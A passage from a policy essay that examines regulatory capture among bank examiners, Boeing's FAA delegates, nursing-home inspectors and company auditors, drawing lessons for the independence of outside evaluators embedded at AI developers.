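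*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) compares the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition. Both use the CAMELS scale, which scores capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns).

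Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. They issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners issued 55% of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points after a first federal examination and improved by about 0.05 points after the state examination that followed. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management, the part of the rating that depends most on the examiner's judgement.

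The leniency seems to have mattered, since states whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures. In the journal version, Agarwal and colleagues are more cautious about the harm, writing that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective. State examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was weak, and local unemployment explained more of the gap than any other factor. Shortages of money and trained staff also explained some of it. The data did not support the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

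CSBS (2018), the association of state bank supervisors, denied that banks had captured its members. It said that the failure of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever allowed to fail, and the government's rescue of other giant banks were better evidence of inconsistent supervision. This is a fair point about capture in general, since both of Washington Mutual's regulators were federal. But it doesn't explain the gap in ratings, and CSBS conceded that it could not challenge the method without access to the ratings.

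The study is only indirect evidence about embedded staff, because it covers periodic examinations of mostly small banks (average assets in 1996 were $95 million or $160 million, depending on the type of bank) and compares agencies instead of following individuals. But it shows that publicly paid examiners from different agencies can apply identical rules to the same bank and reach different results, apparently because their employers have different priorities. A state examiner may sincerely worry about closing the only lender in a struggling town without having any personal ties to the bank.

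*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied career hopes more directly, using about 34,000 CVs of current and former employees of bank regulators from a professional networking site. It compared job moves between 1988 and 2013 with the number of severe enforcement orders that each federal agency issued in each state and year. If regulators were lenient in order to get private-sector jobs later, fewer of them should have moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense. If employers wanted expertise in the rules, strict enforcement should have made that expertise more valuable, so more people should have joined the agencies to acquire it and more should have left to use it in the private sector.

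Both flows rose with enforcement, and arrivals rose about six times as much as departures. This fits the second explanation, which Lucca and colleagues call "regulatory schooling". On this view, the revolving door could make regulators too fond of complicated rules rather than too soft on banks.

Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve", and it has a serious gap because an agency can be strict overall while one examiner goes easy on the bank where she hopes to work. The sample also includes anyone who listed a job at a regulator, and the Federal Reserve employs many people who never examine a bank. Lucca and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 1986 study by Cohen, which found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who later worked in the industry voted more in its favour during their last year in office. Cohen's study is closer to a measurement of drift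 than anything in the banking data because it compares the same people at different times. The timing of the change fits career hopes better than gradual socialisation.

The CVs also show that regulators with postgraduate degrees left about two years earlier than others, a large difference given the median stay of six years. About 88% of people who became regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Higher turnover gives regulators less time to come to share a bank's interests, but it may also remove the people best able to argue with a bank. The CVs don't show whether those who left were stricter.

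### What regulators tried, and the rules up to 2026

The standard remedy is to rotate examiners. The New York Fed tries to move them every few years, and federal regulators generally limit the head of a large-bank team to about five years. Rotation makes sense if the problem is attachment to one bank, but it would have done little at Goldman, where Silva had never worked in supervision before and Segarra was new to the Fed. Federal law addresses career hopes with a cooling-off rule, which bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave, from taking paid work with a bank they oversaw.

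The OCC also planned to move examiners out of the banks' buildings but dropped the idea during Donald Trump's first term, Bloomberg reported. Nobody knows, therefore, whether distance would have made those examiners stricter. An examiner based in a government office would still need the bank's staff to explain its systems, but she would spend her breaks with other examiners.

Comparison across banks looks more promising, because a specialist who sees how six banks handle the same risk is harder to persuade that one bank's weakness is normal. In 2014 the OCC expanded its use of lead experts who make such comparisons. But by Segarra's account, specialists assigned to other banks agreed with her, and people closer to Goldman and to the Fed's lawyers still made the final decision. These specialists can correct a lenient team only if the team must accept their conclusion or explain in writing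 why it doesn't.

In response to the recordings, the Federal Reserve Board began reviewing whether examiners' views were reaching senior officials, according to ProPublica, and senators questioned Dudley, who insisted that supervision was stronger than ever. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, then reviewed the risk of capture at the Federal Reserve in 2017, the OCC in 2019 and the FDIC in 2020. It found that all three had policies to protect examiners' independence but did not always carry them out well, and recommended improvements in areas such as conflicts of interest and the documentation of decisions. Good documentation would show whether anyone had softened a finding between the first draft and the letter to the bank. The reviews did not measure whether examiners' judgement changed over time.

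The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a reason not to attribute every lenient outcome to capture. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, primarily blamed the bank's managers and directors. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they identified. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers.

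Barr's review linked the slowness to looser rules after 2018 and to a change in supervisory policy. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr was judging his predecessor's policies, so this explanation may have suited him, but the open findings suggest that examiners were still seeing problems.

Policy has since moved back towards lighter supervision. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to define "unsafe or unsound" banking practices more narrowly and to focus formal criticism on material financial risks. The Federal Reserve gave its examiners similar instructions the following month, warning them not to be distracted by process and paperwork. It also planned to cut the Board's supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

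One argument for this comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and complains that examiners impose unjustified restrictions out of public view and without any legal oversight. But the findings of 2026 should contain fewer criticisms than those of 2024 even if no examiner's judgement has changed.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Embedded AI evaluators, like resident bank examiners, need the host's staff to explain a complicated business in their daily work. The AI evaluators probably need this help more, because bank examiners have a common rating scale and decades of past cases to compare with.

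The comparison is weakest on legal power. A bank can't turn examiners away, and their agencies can order changes to its practices, remove its managers or end its deposit insurance. METR's six evaluators are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them, so an evaluator who wants to keep that access has a reason to be tactful that no bank examiner has. But the banking record suggests that legal powers are not enough on their own. The New York Fed's lawyers doubted that its powers covered the Santander deal, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors used theirs too slowly.

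Public pay protects examiners from one kind of pressure, since no bank can cut their salaries or choose their replacements. But Beim still found deference among examiners, and state examiners were still lenient towards banks in weak local economies. Public pay also does not stop companies from shopping for a regulator, as Countrywide did. AI developers have even more freedom, because they can decide which outside evaluators to invite.

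Team size also matters. According to the Bank Policy Institute, the OCC reports more than 3,000 full-time examiners and the Federal Reserve more than 2,300, although they cover a great many banks. Krell argues that six people can't audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the material. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and roughly estimated that a public body auditing advanced AI in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff. A larger team can rotate people and give a second group the same evidence. But it can also develop the layers of vetting that weakened findings in New York, so the extra people help most if some of them report separately.

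METR's arrangement is arguably better than the banking model on secrecy. Bank ratings and findings are confidential, and Beim concluded that excessive secrecy at the New York Fed slowed action and strengthened the gatekeepers. METR will publish its findings, so outsiders will be able to compare successive reports. But publication also gives a developer more to lose from harsh wording, and so more reason to argue over it before the report comes out. Readers would need to see the drafts to know whether the developer got its way.

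## Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator

Bank examiners at least work for the government. In American aviation, the people who check most of a new airliner's design for the regulator work for the company that is selling it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new aircraft design, and the law lets it delegate much of the checking to qualified employees of the manufacturer. These delegates act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays, supervises and promotes them. (An AI developer's safety staff would be in a similar position if a regulator accepted their sign-off as its own.)

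Boeing's delegates came under scrutiny after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records, including emails, test results and a staff survey. The records show that several delegates saw a problem and told Boeing but not the FAA. There is much less evidence in them about whether any delegate had stopped seeing problems.

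### How a delegate approves a design

A manufacturer has to show that a design complies with the rules, and the FAA, or a delegate acting for it, has to find that it does. The FAA has used delegates for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries use them too, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product and governments have few engineers to spare.

When Boeing develops flight-control software, its engineers design it and work out what would happen if it failed, including how quickly pilots would react. Boeing then sets out which rules apply and which tests will show compliance. The FAA chooses which findings of compliance to make itself and which to delegate. If it delegates the finding for this software, a delegate at Boeing reviews the engineers' evidence and decides whether it satisfies the rule. The FAA office that oversees Boeing is supposed to review the delegates'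 work, concentrating on the riskiest items, before the FAA certifies the whole aircraft.

Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some were company employees and others were independent consultants, and each had a regular contact at the agency. Since 2009 Boeing has operated under Organization Designation Authorization, in which the FAA authorises the company to run its own unit of delegates. By the time of the MAX, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of them. Boeing managers and advisers stood between the delegates and the FAA's experts, partly to reduce the number of questions those experts had to answer.

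The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an engineer who had worked under both the old and new systems of delegation. He told the *Seattle Times* that under the old system "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if delegates didn't decide as the FAA would. This is one person's recollection, but pay alone can't explain the difference he described, since manufacturers already employed many of the delegates under the old system. The new system changed who appointed delegates and whom they talked to.

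The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 staff. Of these, 24 were engineers, roughly one for every 60 delegates, and only six of the engineers were senior. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX in 2013, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. An international review commissioned by the FAA found that the agency had at first kept some safety-critical work, including safety documents for the software at the centre of both crashes, but later delegated it to Boeing's unit.

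### What the delegates knew

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a faulty reading set it off repeatedly.

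Delegates raised two concerns about MCAS that did not reach the FAA. In 2015 a delegate asked whether the system was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures", and colleagues largely dismissed the question. In June 2016, after a Boeing test pilot struggled with repeated MCAS activations during a flight, a delegate questioned whether airline pilots could cope with them. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation".

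Other delegates seem not to have reported problems they knew about. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Four delegates knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though no rule specifically required them to. In 2017 another delegate knew that an alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors didn't work on most MAX aircraft, but didn't report it as Boeing kept delivering the planes. The alert was not safety-critical, but the certified design required it.

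The case that looks most like a delegate taking Boeing's side dates from June 2013. According to minutes of a Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later told the committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee pointed out that, according to the same record, Boeing would use the name internally and the other description externally.

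Better communication with the delegates would not have solved everything. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds, and did not tell the FAA office that oversaw the company. FAA test pilots in a different office learned of the change because it affected tests they took part in, but they did not pass it on. The oversight office found out only after the first crash.

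The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed "regulatory capture". Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, and the committee concedes that some of the delegates' omissions broke no rule. Its evidence of capture is stronger for the FAA's senior managers than for the delegates. The managers overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

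Many FAA staff also thought industry had too much influence. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service said outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of invited staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

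### Pressure on the delegates

In November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its delegates. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Two senior managers on the MAX programme told the committee that they knew about the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

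The committee's report describes the survey figures inconsistently. In one place, 39% of delegates had "experienced" undue pressure, and in another they had perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim. A single survey also can't show whether pressure was rising. Still, delegates who report pressure know that Boeing wants something their FAA role may not allow. A delegate who had fully adopted Boeing's view might feel no pressure, and the survey would then miss the people whose views had shifted most.

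The FAA had known about the conflict of loyalties for some time. By 2015 it had 13 open enforcement investigations of Boeing, which, according to the committee, found that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing the company. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million and accepted that the two most senior people in its delegation programme "will not advocate" for the company. The FAA sent Boeing two more letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on delegates, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to the inspector general's findings reported in Claims Journal (2020).

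Pressure can also come from how a company divides up work. A Senate Commerce Committee report describes a whistleblower named Kucera, who had to carry out engine conformity tests for the FAA while also preparing the same engines to pass them. This dual role gave him a reason to want the engines to pass, even without threats from a manager.

In a later audit, the inspector general found that the structure of Boeing's programme did "not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent", according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

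### Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner dealt with the FAA on Boeing's behalf. He was the 737's chief technical pilot from 2015 to 2018 and a main contact for the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need for the MAX. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training.

On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The committee cites an email that Forkner sent the agency that day. The FAA agreed, unaware of the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

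That November Forkner told a colleague in an online chat that MCAS was activating at low speed in the simulator. He wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. In January 2017 Forkner again asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of its training documents, saying that it operated far outside normal flight.

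In October 2021 a federal grand jury charged him with six counts of fraud. Prosecutors alleged that he had deceived the FAA group and schemed to defraud Boeing's American airline customers to obtain tens of millions of dollars for Boeing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, in *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. FlightGlobal reported that two counts were dismissed before the trial. On 23 March 2022 a jury acquitted him of the other four after deliberating for less than two hours, according to Koenig, in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

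Forkner's defence was that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the changes that made MCAS more powerful, and AVweb reported that the jury had apparently accepted this. He also said that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat. Prosecutors charged no other individual over the MAX, according to Plane & Pilot's *Boeing Test Pilot Found Not Guilty For His Role in MCAS Fiasco*, while Boeing reached a $2.5 billion settlement.

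The word "unknowingly" supports Forkner's account of what he knew in March. It helps him less with January, because by then he had seen MCAS activate at low speed, although his lawyer said the simulator had been malfunctioning. The acquittal means prosecutors failed to prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but it doesn't establish exactly what he believed when he wrote to the FAA.

Forkner is a poor example of drift whether or not his defence is right, because speaking for Boeing was his job. He had worked at the FAA before he joined Boeing, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram (2022), but any change in his loyalties would have fitted his new role. If his defence is right, the case shows a different danger in relying on one liaison, who can mislead a regulator as badly as a liar can by sincerely passing on an outdated description. The FAA's training experts depended largely on Boeing's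 account of MCAS.

### Did the delegates change?

Boeing's delegates had a conflict of interest from their first day, because Boeing controlled their pay and careers. Nobody has shown that any of them became more lenient over time, and investigators do not appear to have compared how the same person judged similar problems early and late in the job. Boeing could have broken down its 2016 survey by years of service to look for a pattern, though long-serving delegates might also differ because the unhappy ones had left.

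The internal emails are the closest evidence in this case to an evaluator's private notes. They show that in 2015 and 2016, delegates were more critical within Boeing than they were to the FAA. Pressure, or a narrow idea of what they had to report, explains this much better than a sincere change of view. The emails also count against the idea that Boeing chose only people who would never object, although its power to appoint delegates made this possible.

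However, email evidence is biased towards this conclusion, because delegates who notice a fault and complain leave a record, while those who have gradually come to regard it as normal do not. The delegates who knew about the ten-second test and told nobody at the FAA may have feared for their careers, thought that their duty ended with the written requirements, or learned over years at Boeing to see the result as unremarkable.

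### The 2020 law and the years since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve each new delegate at companies that design aircraft, which limits the employer's power to select lenient ones. It also prohibits supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with delegates' work, including by threatening them, harassing them or giving them conflicting duties. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop delegates and agency staff from talking to each other.

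The third of these provisions matters most for the concerns about MCAS. A delegate who worried about the single sensor in 2015 would now have a legal right to call an FAA engineer. But delegates may not use this right, and the manufacturer still pays them. The law also doesn't require companies to rotate delegates. If the main problem is pressure from the employer, rotation would do little good, because the next delegate would have the same employer.

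Boeing also moved the management of its delegates away from the design engineers and business units in 2021, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise the delegates.

An expert panel created by the 2020 law then spent a year examining the company. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, found that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that Boeing could still retaliate through delegates' salaries and their ranking for furloughs (temporary layoffs). Delegates were among the employees who doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them.

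Some employees told the panel that they hadn't received an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. The panel also found that both Boeing and the FAA had overruled delegates' findings. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation. Its chief executive urged employees to speak up, according to ABC17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*.

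The interviews are better evidence of fear than of how often retaliation happens, since a missed raise can have other causes. Boeing's lawyers briefed some interviewees beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Comparing the panel's findings with the 39% from 2016 can't show whether pressure had fallen, because the panel asked different questions in a different way. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

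In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for safety violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee outside the delegation unit had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the delegate had already decided that the aircraft did not comply. If the allegation is accurate, the delegate's judgement was sound and the pressure came from a colleague, three years after Congress outlawed interference by supervisors.

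The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years from June 2025. The FAA has been more cautious about the final safety certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It had stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In late September 2025 it let the company issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

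This schedule could produce the kind of evidence that the MAX investigations lacked. As with the alternating bank examinations, someone could compare how many defects Boeing's delegates and the government inspectors find, as long as Boeing can't choose which aircraft its delegates inspect. Repeating the comparison for the same delegates a few years later would help show whether they had changed.

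## Nursing-home inspectors and company auditors

Boeing's 2016 survey asked delegates about pressure but did not measure their sympathy with the company. Researchers have measured such sympathy among government nursing-home inspectors and accountants who audit companies. Their surveys found people who side with the organisations they oversee, and some linked this to leniency, but they provide much less evidence on whether anyone's sympathies changed. In experiments, people seem to lean towards a side almost as soon as they are assigned to it, which further complicates the question of change.

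### Inspectors in Australian nursing homes

Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, used data from Australian nursing-home inspectors to distinguish three forms of capture: identification with the industry, sympathy with the particular problems homes have in meeting standards, and a lack of toughness. An inspector who showed one form did not necessarily show the others. For example, an inspector might know how hard it is to hire night nurses and still want to punish a home that leaves residents unattended.

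Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. Hoping for a future job in the industry predicted identification and sympathy, but having worked there before did not. This fits the career-hopes explanation, although some inspectors may have wanted to work in nursing homes because they already liked the people who ran them.

Neither these attitudes nor the career variables explained much about how tough inspectors were in practice, which is a problem for theories of capture. The design of Australian inspections may be part of the reason. Small teams judged each home against 31 broad standards, and *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reports that different raters' scores agreed very closely, with reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That leaves little room for one inspector's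 sympathies to affect a rating, though all the inspectors could have shared the same leniency. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai's study of 410 nursing-home chief executives, also describes the range of available sanctions as narrow, so a tough inspector and a soft one may often have done the same thing.

Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time, so those who stayed tended to be more lenient.

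They concluded that capture depends on the situation and is not a lasting trait set by a person's career history. *Regulating Aged Care* gives an American example. Inspectors visited a home in a large city after a paramedic complained that two nurses had stood waiting for the ambulance instead of trying to resuscitate a patient, who died. They found rodent droppings, staff with no training in resuscitation, and many residents who had been getting their evening sleeping pills at 8 a.m. for three weeks. The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but they responded weakly because a lawyer for another home had recently given them such a gruelling time that they couldn't face a second fight. Nothing suggests that they sympathised with the home, and a ban on industry jobs wouldn't have made them firmer, though a good government lawyer might have.

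Makkai and Braithwaite call restrictions on hiring from or into the industry a flawed policy. That seems too strong, since their own data link hopes of an industry job to sympathy with the industry. The weak link they found between attitudes and enforcement also may not hold in AI evaluation, where there is no agreed rating scale and much more depends on individual judgement.

They also didn't think all capture was bad. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) quotes their remark that regulators shouldn't believe harm to General Motors is "of no consequence to America". Reiss finds both good and bad results of closeness at the FAA. The agency's promise not to punish airlines for most safety problems they disclosed produced about 900,000 reports. But a senior inspector's close relationship with managers at Southwest Airlines apparently led the agency to ignore a warning about fatigue cracks.

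### Auditors who identify with their clients

Auditors check a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays them. In 2000 the Independence Standards Board, which then set independence rules for American auditors, named familiarity with the client as one of five threats to independence. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) points out that an auditor also needs familiarity to understand the client's business.

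Researchers have studied the problem by measuring identification, the degree to which a person counts an organisation as part of who they are. They often use a questionnaire that Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published in 1992. Respondents report, for example, whether criticism of the organisation feels like a personal insult and whether they say "we" or "they" when talking about it. Employees commonly say "we" about their employer, but an outside auditor who says it about a client may have begun to take the client's side, or may just have picked up a habit of speech.

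American auditors who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the accounting treatment the client preferred, which Öhman and Svanberg (2015) describe as a tendency to accept the client's accounts uncritically. Those who identified more with the auditing profession were less likely to do so. Bauer (2011) draws on social identity theory to argue that professional identification has this effect only when auditors have their profession in mind as they make the judgement. An embedded evaluator who spends the whole week among a developer's engineers would get few reminders of their own profession, which is one reason to bring evaluators back to their own office regularly.

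Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, found a similar pattern among 141 Swedish auditors at firms outside the Big Four, the four largest accounting networks. Auditors who identified more with clients were more likely to give way to them and to do other things that lower audit quality. In a survey of 198 auditors in Sweden, Neidermeyer and colleagues (2017) found that auditors were less objective when the client's managers were inspiring leaders. Identification explained only part of this effect. An auditor can apparently be won over by an impressive chief executive without feeling part of the company, much as Kwak's account of status would predict.

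None of these surveys can show drift, because each measured its auditors' views only once. If auditors who had served a client for many years identified with it more than newcomers did, they might have grown closer to it, but those who disliked the client might also have moved to other work. Suppose 20 auditors start with a new client and ten of them feel close to it. Five years later, nine of those ten still work with the client, but only three of the others do. The share who feel close to it has risen from 50% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind.

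It is also uncertain whether identifying with a client causes leniency or results from it. An auditor who gives way in a dispute, perhaps because a boss insisted, may warm to the client afterwards to feel better about the decision. A survey would then find the two together even though the leniency came first.

### Bias that needs no time to develop

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether a person's side changes their honest opinion, which could only be inferred from the surveys. Their first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms in the United States, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hard accounting cases. The researchers told half of them that they were the company's external auditor, and the other half that an outside investor had hired them.

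In one case, a company has paid $200 million for a majority share in an American football team that steadily loses money and owes more than its assets are worth. The company records $212 million of goodwill, an asset meant to represent the value of a business beyond what it owns and owes. Some board members doubt that the team will ever earn anything. The auditor must decide whether to accept the goodwill figure.

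Across the five cases, auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for an investor. The difference is modest but statistically significant, and it came from a line or two of text about an imaginary client. The auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. Neither age nor years of experience made a difference.

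The experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. An investor's adviser has some reason to be too cautious, so part of the gap may exist because those advisers judged too harshly.

In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 people who were not professional auditors into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. Everyone received the same information about a company. A panel of eight accounting and finance professors had valued it at $14 million, which gave the researchers an independent standard for comparison. The agents first advised their clients, then each wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The researchers told the agents to be as impartial as possible in this valuation and offered a bonus for coming within $3 million of the professors' figure.

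The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap of nearly $8 million is more than half the professors' valuation. Whether agents earned a fixed fee, shared in their client's gains or could hope for future business had no significant effect on these private valuations. This extends the idea of self-serving judgement, because working for one side was enough to bias even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from the bias and could lose a bonus because of it.

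A third experiment, with another 112 people, varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their client, some sat beside the client but exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. The agents' private valuations again favoured their clients, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents, but how well they knew the client made no significant difference.

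That result is only weak evidence against socialisation. A few minutes of talk about hobbies and home towns is much less contact than a year of working in adjacent offices, and 56 agents spread over six combinations of side and closeness could easily be too few to detect a moderate effect. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may simply have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier advice. They also note that nobody in their experiments faced punishment for fraud, as a real auditor might.

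A developer's policy or safety employee who argues to a regulator that a model is safe, and then has to assess it impartially for colleagues, is in nearly the same position as the agents in these experiments. The experiments fit embedded evaluators less closely, because evaluators should never have to argue the developer's case. If the findings carry over, it would be a mistake to let evaluators help write the developer's safety claims before judging them.

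### Why honesty and disclosure don't solve it

The private valuations matter because they appear to have been sincere. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their realising it. Penalties for fraud therefore do little here. They are also remote and unlikely, whereas an unhappy client is an immediate problem.

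Asking people to correct for their own bias doesn't work well either. In the second experiment, the agents knew their role had affected them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought the role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Those figures also show a problem with disclosure. If the buyers' agents had honestly disclosed the size of their bias, they would have understated it by a factor of about 30. A reader who knew only that an agent worked for the buyer would be no better able to work out the right correction.

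Disclosure can also make advice worse. In an article reported by Decision Science News, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argue that advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because they have given a warning. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* adds that people struggle to undo the influence of bad advice once they have heard it, because the first figure they hear anchors their own estimate.

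Disclosure is more useful when someone can act on it by choosing a different evaluator or ordering a second opinion. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also asks evaluators to mitigate conflicts of interest, which probably matters more than disclosing them.

### Rotating the partner

Many countries try to limit attachment between auditors and clients by rotation. Under partner rotation, the audit firm keeps the client but replaces the engagement partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to a five-year limit for engagement partners at listed companies. If auditors become more lenient as they get to know a client, audits should get worse during those five years and improve when a new partner arrives.

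Two American studies did not find that the quality of financial reporting fell significantly over an audit partner's five years with a client, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020), a trade publication. They also found little or no evidence that bringing in a new partner improved the audit. One found some signs that quality declined under the new partner, who may have known less about the client. Robert Whited, a co-author of that study, told the publication that his team saw no improvement in the new partner's first year or two.

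But these studies can't show what happens in a partner's eighth or twelfth year, because American partners don't stay that long with a listed client. In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (2006), Peter Carey and Roger Simnett studied Australian audits from 1995, before rotation became compulsory there. They found that partners with long tenure were less likely to warn that a company might not survive. They found no such effect on another common measure, unusual accounting adjustments to profit. The American and Australian results are compatible if attachment takes more than five years to affect an audit, but the countries and measures differ too much to be sure.

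Data from China show more directly what auditors do. Chinese audit reports name the responsible partners, so researchers can see when a partner changes (CUHK Business School). *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) also uses data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the new partner's first year, and they were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year.

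The second increase is more revealing. Socialisation can explain why a new partner may find problems that the old one had stopped noticing, but a departing partner has been with the client longest and should be the most attached to it. Lennox and colleagues discuss a peer-review effect, in which departing partners expect a successor to examine their work. If partners correct more errors when they expect that, they could probably have corrected them earlier, but may have knowingly tolerated them or not looked very hard. Either way, expecting a check seems to produce some of the benefit usually credited to a new partner's perspective, and an organisation could create that expectation without moving anyone.

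The adjustments may not be a sign of better auditing, since a new partner who doesn't understand the business may insist on unnecessary ones. Lennox and colleagues also found the benefit only in the years immediately around the change of partner, so it may be brief.

Allowing partners to return after a break creates another problem. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that former partners were more likely to come back when the client had just had larger audit adjustments under someone else. Returning partners then treated their old clients more favourably than other partners did, as measured by how often they issued a modified opinion, which is a report that expresses reservations about the accounts. A company that has had a strict auditor for a couple of years has a reason to want its old one back. Rotation then gives the company another chance to select a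 lenient auditor, and may preserve an attachment it was supposed to end.

### Rotating the firm

Firm rotation goes further and requires the company to hire a different audit firm. The new auditors share less history with the company, and the original firm no longer has an interest in keeping the client for decades. But the whole new team starts with little knowledge of the company.

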